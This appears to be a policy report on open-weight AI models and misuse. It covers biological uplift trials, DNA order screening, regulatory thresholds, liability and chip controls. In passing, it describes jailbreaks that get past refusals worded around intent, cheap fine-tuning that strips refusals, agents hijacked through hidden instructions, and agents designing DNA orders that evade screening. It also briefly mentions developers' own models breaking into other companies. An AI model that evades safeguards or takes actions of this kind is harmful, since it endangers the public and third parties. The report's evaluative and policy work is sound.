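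Wallace and colleagues compared this version with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of the practical knowledge that protocols leave out, but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

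It was generally more capable than the other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), but often only slightly. In tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

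That comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the same dangerous training to the models it was compared with. OpenAI had removed about half of some biology data from gpt-oss's original training, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar closed model without that reduction, so such light filtering evidently gave little protection. Removing far more of the data might work better, but the study did not test this.

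The finding is now mainly of historical interest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 open-weight models on newer versions of the biology knowledge tests that SecureBio had used for gpt-oss. Reflection AI is a US developer, and Beam is its first open-weight model.

| Subject of test | Human expert score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
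| Virology, text questions only | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, with scores from 48% to 61%. They included gpt-oss-120b, so the best newer model improved on its score by at most 13 points in 15 months. Models had already outscored experts on written questions by then, and the laboratory trial shows that such scores may be a poor guide to what a novice can do.

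Reflection AI also ran its own small trial. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group working without a model. The groups were also too small to show whether the 56-point score was a fluke or a sign that a minority of novices can get much more out of these models.

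| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Closed, mid-2025 | Written and computer problems | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Closed, mid-2025 | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Open-weight, 2026 | Written plan | 3 of 20 scored above zero, no group without a model |

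*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found a trend in favour of the people with AI, but it had only ten participants and used older OpenAI models. As of early December 2026, no one has published a laboratory trial of the latest models, though Reflection AI says it has begun work on one.

OpenAI and Reflection AI each asked how much its own model would add to what people could already download. In August 2025 the comparison was with models like Kimi K2, and by November 2026 it was with Kimi K3. The "boiling frog" objection is about this changing baseline.

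Incumbents responded differently to similar uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. METR proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, so that a developer could tighten its safeguards if the results were worrying, but acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards after release, and if it waited for such a trial first, the model would probably be outdated by the time it was published.

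### Checks on DNA orders

Some controls work the same way whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A group using a downloaded model without safeguards would still have to pass these checks.

Screening constrains small actors only if they can't buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice and became the subject of government orders and proposed laws. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have parallel efforts. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US.

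For now, American DNA screening rules do not cover privately funded groups, which matter most here. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy covers federally funded science and that Congress would have to act to cover everyone else. A university laboratory with a government grant has to follow the policy, but a private group using its own money is screened only if its supplier chooses to screen.

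Models may also make screening less reliable. One of the practical biology tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can design an order that screening software would miss. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outscored the median human expert on this task. In Reflection AI's tests, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, averaged 46% on it. Nobody placed a real order, there were only ten test cases, and other AI models did the grading. These scores are a reason to improve the screening software, but they don't show that the orders would have fooled a commercial supplier.

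Even a modest drop in the reliability of screening would matter if more people tried to order dangerous DNA. Suppose ten groups a year try and screening stops nine. If better models doubled the number of groups and reduced the share stopped from 90% to 80%, four would get through instead of one. These numbers are invented, and the real number of groups may well be zero in most years.

DNA screening would not have stopped Aum, which bought live bacteria, so suppliers of microbes need to check their customers too. Laboratories that work for hire could also catch attackers by checking who their customers are and what they are making. GovAI expects that companies may eventually automate much laboratory work, with models designing experiments and learning from the results. Without such checks, an attacker who could rent an automated laboratory might no longer need the hands-on skill that Aum's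 scientists and Active Site's novices lacked.

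## Whom the rules reach: large developers, startups and open-weight models

A DNA supplier can check an order whichever model the customer used. But most laws about AI models apply to the companies that train them, and impose their main duties only on the largest. Legislators have mostly measured size by revenue and by the compute used to train a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines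 of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced that spending test with California's $500 million revenue test.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test and sets lower compute thresholds. As Gomes explains, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic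 risk because of its capabilities.

Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. De Gregorio (2025) objected in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the term "free and open-source" was ambiguous. A strict definition would exclude most open-weight models because their developers keep the training data secret, while a loose one could let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The ambiguity matters less for the most dangerous models because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, but someone has to recognise that a model poses that risk. Özcan and colleagues urged the EU's AI Office to prevent a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open-weight models face very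 little.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and covers only the companies that signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model two months later. A separate White House scheme reviews leading models for hacking ability, but The Next Web reported in the summer that the scheme did not yet cover open models.

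### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main power |
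|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, even for internal use |

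The SAFE AI Act would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose an immediate danger, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models still trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months then, they will match closed models released 11 to 14 months from now.

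The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its original July text, has the most detailed thresholds. Like SB 53, it starts at 10^26 operations. It then classifies developers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting their affiliates. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, while the licensed independent organisations would assess only the very large ones. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these numbers may change.

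The July text treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It also partly addresses the "boiling frog" problem by letting a developer discount information available elsewhere only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Under that clause, a developer could not use the existence of an equally dangerous open-weight model as an excuse. A neighbouring clause weakens this, because it counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available.

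### Z.ai against the thresholds

Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That is about a fifth of the revenue threshold for the main duties in California's and New York's laws. But investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, roughly 620 times its 2025 revenue and up from $7 billion when it went public in January.

CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will reach $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year, Z.ai would become a large developer in 2029. By then, GLM-5.3's weights will have been public for more than two years.

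A revenue test is especially likely to miss companies that publish their models. People who use a closed model, or their employers, usually pay its developer, but a developer may earn nothing from people who download its model. A company that publishes its model can therefore fall far below the revenue threshold while a company with an equally capable closed model and the same number of users is above it.

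Z.ai would meet the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold of $50 million. If its revenue doubled each year, it totaled about $184 million from 2023 to 2025. Z.ai would then count as a large developer if it spent $1 billion in 36 months. That is $333 million a year, more than three times its 2025 revenue, but a company valued at $65 billion can raise that by selling shares. It would fall far short of the "very large" category.

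*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the bill includes a spending test because a revenue test alone would miss a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. The July text only partly fixes this problem, because a developer must meet both tests to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years and sold nothing would still not count.

All the American tests above also depend on compute, and Z.ai might fall short there too. A common rule of thumb for the operations needed to train a language model is:

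operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Many open-weight models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the American threshold of 10^26 and a little below the European threshold of 10^25. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count later training, such as the reinforcement learning that Z.ai credits for GLM-5.3's gains. For the hypothetical model, later training would have to use 39% as much compute as the original run to bring the total to 10^25, and almost 13 times as much to bring it to 10^26. CAISI gives no compute figure for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's position relative to these thresholds is uncertain.

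That uncertainty also affects proposals without a revenue test. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy test every system trained with more than 10^26 operations and would fine developers that don't comply at least $1 million a day.

| Rule | Threshold for the main duties | Z.ai, on its 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Not covered |
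| FRONTIER Act, large (July text) | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Passes on revenue, the rest unknown |
| FRONTIER Act, very large (July text) | Over 10^26 operations, over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Not covered |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 operations | Depends on compute |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Depends on compute or designation |
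| White House accord | Signature | Did not sign |

Fixed compute thresholds also cover fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider better algorithms when they review the thresholds, but it only lets them raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the one for compute.

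The EU can regulate Z.ai most easily. De Gregorio notes that the AI Act applies whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example by publishing it on Hugging Face, and the Commission's power to designate models doesn't depend on compute. Collecting a fine from a company in Beijing would be harder, although Z.ai would have a reason to comply if it wanted European customers. China's own rules don't solve this problem, because they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, as The Next Web reports.

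### A startup and a hosting company

Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune a downloaded model for testing companies' security. Its revenue is too low for the main duties in California and New York or the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers to apply. It might still be an ordinary frontier developer if the downloaded model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run as well as in later changes, but it is unclear from the text whether someone who only made the changes has "trained" the model.

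The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification is large enough. The indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the hypothetical model above, that would be 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 2,400 times what the startup used. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because removing a model's refusals takes far too little training to reach the threshold.

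The startup may still have to pay for harm. Gomes points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies that deploy a modified model liable for damage the model causes. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

When a startup builds on a closed model, the rules indirectly cover its product, because the large developer that supplies the model has to assess it and keep its safeguards working. The startup can avoid most of this coverage by choosing a downloadable model from a developer below the thresholds.

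None of the rules in the table above apply to a company that only hosts other people's models, because it hasn't trained any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which bind only developers, with SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would also have placed duties on companies supplying compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### Whether to exempt small firms

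Compliance, like a safeguards team, has fixed costs that take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. Rules meant to make incumbents safer could therefore protect them from competition. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, warned against requirements that "bar new entrants".

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Graduated duties are one way to do this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have required developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue to report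 on their models and on serious incidents, and would have placed heavier duties only on those with over $500 million. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* approved of having some visibility into developers between the two thresholds, but noted that almost every developer was "either a 'large' or nothing".

De Gregorio adds that open-weight developers of any size can't fulfil some duties. They can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model, so a law that requires monitoring implicitly favours closed models. Whether this is unfair depends on why the law requires monitoring. If a particular model must be monitored to prevent a catastrophe, the developer has a good reason not to publish its weights.

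The main argument against exempting small firms is that the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A model that helps someone shut down a power grid does the same damage whether its developer earned $10 million or $10 billion. An exemption may also attract risky projects to small firms, since a dangerous model costs less to release there. Counting affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does, stops a large company from avoiding the rules by moving the work to a subsidiary, but it doesn't stop investors from funding an independent firm.

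Legislators could base the duties on what a model can do and still keep costs low for small firms. De Gregorio recommends controls on specific dangerous capabilities that tests have demonstrated. A small firm may not be able to afford those tests, but a government can run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, suggests that while there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release. More entrants would mean more models to test, though a quick screening test would show that many need no further testing.

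Some duties are light enough that no developer needs an exemption. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) notes that the law has no size threshold, so it covers open-source developers. The June draft would have overridden AB 2013. These summaries do little to prevent misuse, but telling the government about a model's dangerous capabilities before release could be almost as light a burden if the government did the testing.

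### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

Liability can't always replace these thresholds, although having to pay for the harm its models caused would give even a small developer some reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to take care when the possible damage is much greater than its assets.

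Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected damage (0.5% of $10 billion), so society gains ten times what it costs. But the developer compares the cost with its own expected loss. It will pay for the precaution only if:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability × the smaller of its assets and the damage

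| Developer's assets | Expected loss avoided by the precaution | Pays $5 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.1 million | No |
| $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| $65 billion | $50 million | Yes |

The developer with $2 billion takes the precaution even though it could pay for only a fifth of the disaster. In this example, liability would lead any firm with more than $1 billion to do the same. So not all entrants are judgment-proof. Z.ai's shareholders, for example, had about $65 billion to lose in July, if a court could make the company pay.

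Large developers also couldn't pay for the worst disasters, so liability gives them too little reason to prevent them. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion in damage, halving the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected damage a year. A company worth $65 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only $325 million, so it wouldn't take a precaution that cost $1 billion a year. Liability deters more kinds of accident when a company has more assets, but few companies could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

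Victims also have to show whose model the attacker used, which they often can't do if it was an open-weight model running on a private machine. If they could trace only one disaster in 20, the developer with $65 billion would expect the precaution in the first example to save it only $2.5 million, so it would no longer pay $5 million for it. The attacker usually can't pay damages either, which is one reason societies rely on prison to deter serious crime.

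Legislators could require developers to insure against the full $10 billion in damage. The premium would be about $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, so any insured developer would take the precaution, provided the insurer could verify it. But a startup with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford either premium. That may be the right result for a firm that can do $10 billion of damage, but it creates the same barrier to entry that exemptions are meant to avoid.

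Safety requirements that apply before any harm occurs are less affected by the judgment-proof problem. A startup that would ignore a 1% chance of bankruptcy will still pay attention to a regulator who can stop its release next week. Shavell's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on liability alone for the small firms that the thresholds exempt.

None of the American proposals has solved this. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability is the part of OpenAI's plan that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a single principle. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the accidents of July 2026, when developers' own models broke into other companies, better than it fits deliberate misuse, because an attacker who gives a model a target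 intends what it does.

### Rules that don't depend on the developer

Developers can't carry out some proposed duties once they have published a model's weights. Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anthropic could do that with Fable 5. Z.ai can switch off its own service, but it can't stop a copy of GLM-5.3 on somebody else's machine. The bill, if applied strictly, would forbid publishing the weights of any model it covers. If it applied only to the developer's own service, it wouldn't affect downloaded copies.

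#### Cloud and hosting companies

Hosts, the companies that rent out computing power, can still act after a model's weights are published, because many people who download a large model need to rent a machine to run it. A law could require hosts to check customers' identities, keep records and report signs of an attack. Unlike rules for developers, such a law would affect small actors directly, especially those who can't afford their own chips.

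SB 1047 would have imposed a narrower duty, requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. This would miss almost anyone who runs a model someone else trained. Eight data-centre chips are enough to run a hypothetical trillion-parameter model, but if each performs 10^15 operations a second and works at 40% of capacity, they would need about 1,000 years to reach the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations. To catch misuse, the duty would have to cover small rentals too, including those of many innocent researchers and businesses.

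A host that rents out bare machines may have only identity checks to rely on. The 2024 Senate bill had a section on overseeing chips and "infrastructure-as-a-service", the business of renting out such machines. Identity checks would help investigators after an attack and might deter people who want to stay anonymous, but a criminal with a stolen identity could get past weak checks.

Customers could avoid a duty on hosts by moving to hosts in countries without one, or by buying their own chips. The duty would therefore work best against attackers with little money and few contacts. Well-funded groups could get around it, although they would lose some time and convenience.

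#### The chip rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Earlier controls restricted the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them abroad.

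If the time between Moonshot's major releases doubled to a year or more, as The Business Times' sources expect, defenders would have longer to adapt to each model. But that estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and the government may grant the licences the rule requires. It also assumes the developers won't respond, though they could use Chinese chips or find more efficient methods.

Smuggling is another way around the controls. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. At the same speed and utilisation as before, they could do the 7.2 × 10^24 operations for the hypothetical model in about 40 days. A developer needs far more compute than this for experiments and failed attempts, so the controls can still slow it down, but they are unlikely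 to stop a determined company from finishing one particular model. Enforcement is also in doubt. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

The rule can do almost nothing about models that are already public. Each copy of GLM-5.3 needs only three to five chips, so the smuggled chips alone could run more than 1,000 private copies. The rule also doesn't affect an attacker in a country that can buy chips freely. At most, it can delay the next dangerous open-weight model from China.

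#### Restrictions on downloads

A government could order websites such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model or check who downloads it. This would work best before release, when nobody else has a copy. After that, it would mostly deter casual users. Withdrawal may achieve little. For example, more control pages for ARTEX, the free attack framework, appeared after its developer took the code down than before.

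Taking down modified versions may be more useful. Many small actors rely on others to remove a large model's refusals, and fewer would find these versions if the main websites took them down quickly. This would take a lot of work, because Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Someone with enough skill could still make a private version from the original weights.

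Gomes argues that restrictions of this kind would heavily burden poorer countries. Public cloud companies have data centres in only 39 countries and offer the chips that AI needs in only 30 of them. For many organisations elsewhere, downloading a small model is the only way to use AI without sending their data abroad. A restriction that applied only to models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this burden, because most of the models that run on ordinary computers would remain available.

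Gomes would rather put the controls in the chips. Future chips could verify what they are running and limit large jobs that nobody has approved, so even a downloaded model would face some supervision. But this could work only on new chips, and existing ones can already run GLM-5.3. The limit would also have to be low enough to apply to a machine with three to five chips, which would bring many ordinary users under the same supervision.

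## Do safety practices spread to newer developers or wear away?

Few of these rules bind a newer developer like Z.ai, so most of what it does to prevent misuse is voluntary. The established developers' practices also began as voluntary ones. Safety frameworks became an established practice at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees that if tests show a model has crossed a danger threshold, it will apply safeguards it has named in advance or not release the model. Nearly all the frameworks have thresholds for hacking and for weapons of mass destruction. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

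In 2026, to some extent, newer developers adopted safety practices and competition led established developers to drop them. Wider adoption could help newer developers handle dangerous capabilities more carefully as they acquire them, but even the best-monitored models will become easier to misuse if competition makes established developers drop the practices.

### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. CAISI noted that Z.ai also published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability or safeguards.

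Outside testers disagreed about how safe the model was. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set, which suggests it had no working safeguards. But when CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even after CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

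But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component, the model never refused, even over hundreds of steps. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

The two sets of results are compatible if the model's refusals depend mainly on how a request is worded. CAISI's 30 requests made the user's harmful intent explicit, while the attack-building tasks looked like ordinary security work. A safeguard based on wording stops people who say what they are planning, but it does little against attackers who leave that out or who claim to have permission, as many of those in Cisco Talos's files did.

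CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison may therefore understate the safeguards that Z.ai's customers encounter. An attacker with a private copy would not face any such filters, and could also remove the refusals that CAISI observed.

GLM-5.2's strongest safety results were in protecting its own users. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model also resisted automated attempts for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the American closed models. Z.ai has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking because it harms paying customers, whereas a customer who uses the model for an attack harms somebody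 else.

Two months later, Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 differently.

| | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to public weights | 3 days | About two weeks |
| Access before the weights were public | Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service | Z.ai's paying customers, plus selected security partners for safety tests |
| Z.ai's own hacking results | None published | Scores on two tests |
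| Outside view of the safeguards | Mixed (CAISI), no refusals (SaferAI) | Weak (Anthropic) |

Part of this was real adoption of incumbents' practices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model also became much better at building attacks than the company had intended. Z.ai then published the scores and delayed releasing the weights. Changing a release because of a worrying test result is the basic idea of a safety framework, even if Z.ai had not written the rule down beforehand. Z.ai's public record of 2,436 flaws also resembles the counts Anthropic published for Mythos Preview.

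Other parts were closer to a formality. Axios reported on the day of the launch that the delay would last two weeks while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls, so Z.ai had chosen the length of the delay before it finished testing. An if-then commitment would also have specified a test result that would lead Z.ai to keep the weights private.

The delay could still have helped defenders, though not by much. About six weeks into Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched only 14% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Z.ai's partners had only about two weeks.

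The delay also seems to have covered only part of the GLM-5.3 family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had published the weights of the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, but not yet those of the full model. Flash is also capable of harm, since it built a working attack on a known Chrome flaw for Anthropic's researcher.

Z.ai's approach differed most from the incumbents' in that its restrictions ended when it published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai still published the weights. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also had direct experience of the danger, since its own models had broken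 into Hugging Face in July.

Z.ai's written guidance is more thorough than its practice. Z.ai and Concordia AI produced a guide on how open-weight developers should think about attackers and accumulating risk, but its recommendations are general and do not commit Z.ai to following them with its next model.

### After gpt-oss

OpenAI had set a more demanding example a year earlier, when it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. These included training the model to be as dangerous as possible, and OpenAI published the method and results. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

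OpenAI's study could not show how a DeepSeek or Alibaba model would behave after the dangerous training, because OpenAI gave that training only to its own model. This weakens one possible defence of the two companies, that if gpt-oss added little risk, a similar model released a few weeks later should add even less. The two companies may have run tests and not published the results. Özcan and colleagues write that outsiders "can only take their word for it".

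Critics also fault OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against the other models available at the time, a baseline that shifts with every release, and for doing so under its own internal rules, with no outside body overseeing the decision.

A few weeks was too short for a new practice to spread, but by 2026 there were more signs that it was spreading. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and Moonshot said it had deliberately limited the next version's hacking ability. Reflection AI, a new American developer, published biology results for its first model and ran a small trial with novices. None of this amounts to a worst-case study like OpenAI's, but both companies took steps that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not taken publicly in 2025.

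### Scores for nine developers

The best comparative data come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine leading companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The maximum score is 4.3 (an A+). The table also includes scores from a year earlier, when the *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered only seven companies.

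| Developer | Country | Published safety framework by June 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US (Google) | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | No | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | – | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 |
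| DeepSeek | China | No | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | No | – | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies in both editions improved. Z.ai's gain of 0.26 points was as large as any and narrowed its gap with Anthropic from 2.02 points to 1.78. But the indicators changed over the year, so small differences mean little. Z.ai's grade also fell from D to D− between the winter and summer editions.

Being small does not explain a low score. Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world, scored almost the same as the much smaller Z.ai. xAI and Meta also had far more money than Z.ai, but xAI scored lower and Meta scored less than half a point higher. Anthropic scored highest, well ahead of Google, a much bigger company.

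Country seems to be only a rough guide to a company's score. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the American scores vary widely, and xAI's is below the Chinese average. Mistral has the lowest score of all, even though it is based in the EU, which has the most developed AI law.

The four companies without a framework are all from outside the United States, and all four are known for publishing weights. This set of nine companies can't show whether country or release method matters, because it includes no Chinese developer of only closed models and no American developer that relies mainly on open weights.

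Mistral said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalised open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. This is partly true, since one indicator concerns whether users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. But an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities or set up a whistleblowing channel as easily as anyone else. Mistral received an F in five of the six areas and a D− in the other, so the way it releases models can't explain most of its result.

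A small comparison of models, rather than companies, suggests that release method has its own effect. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted misuse better than all three of these open-weight models. Two are Chinese, but Nemotron comes from Nvidia, one of the richest American companies, so country or lack of money is less likely to be the whole explanation. Ubicloud attributes part of the gap to what the open models reveal in their written reasoning. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Ubicloud is a cloud company that paid another firm for the study, and the study included only one closed model.

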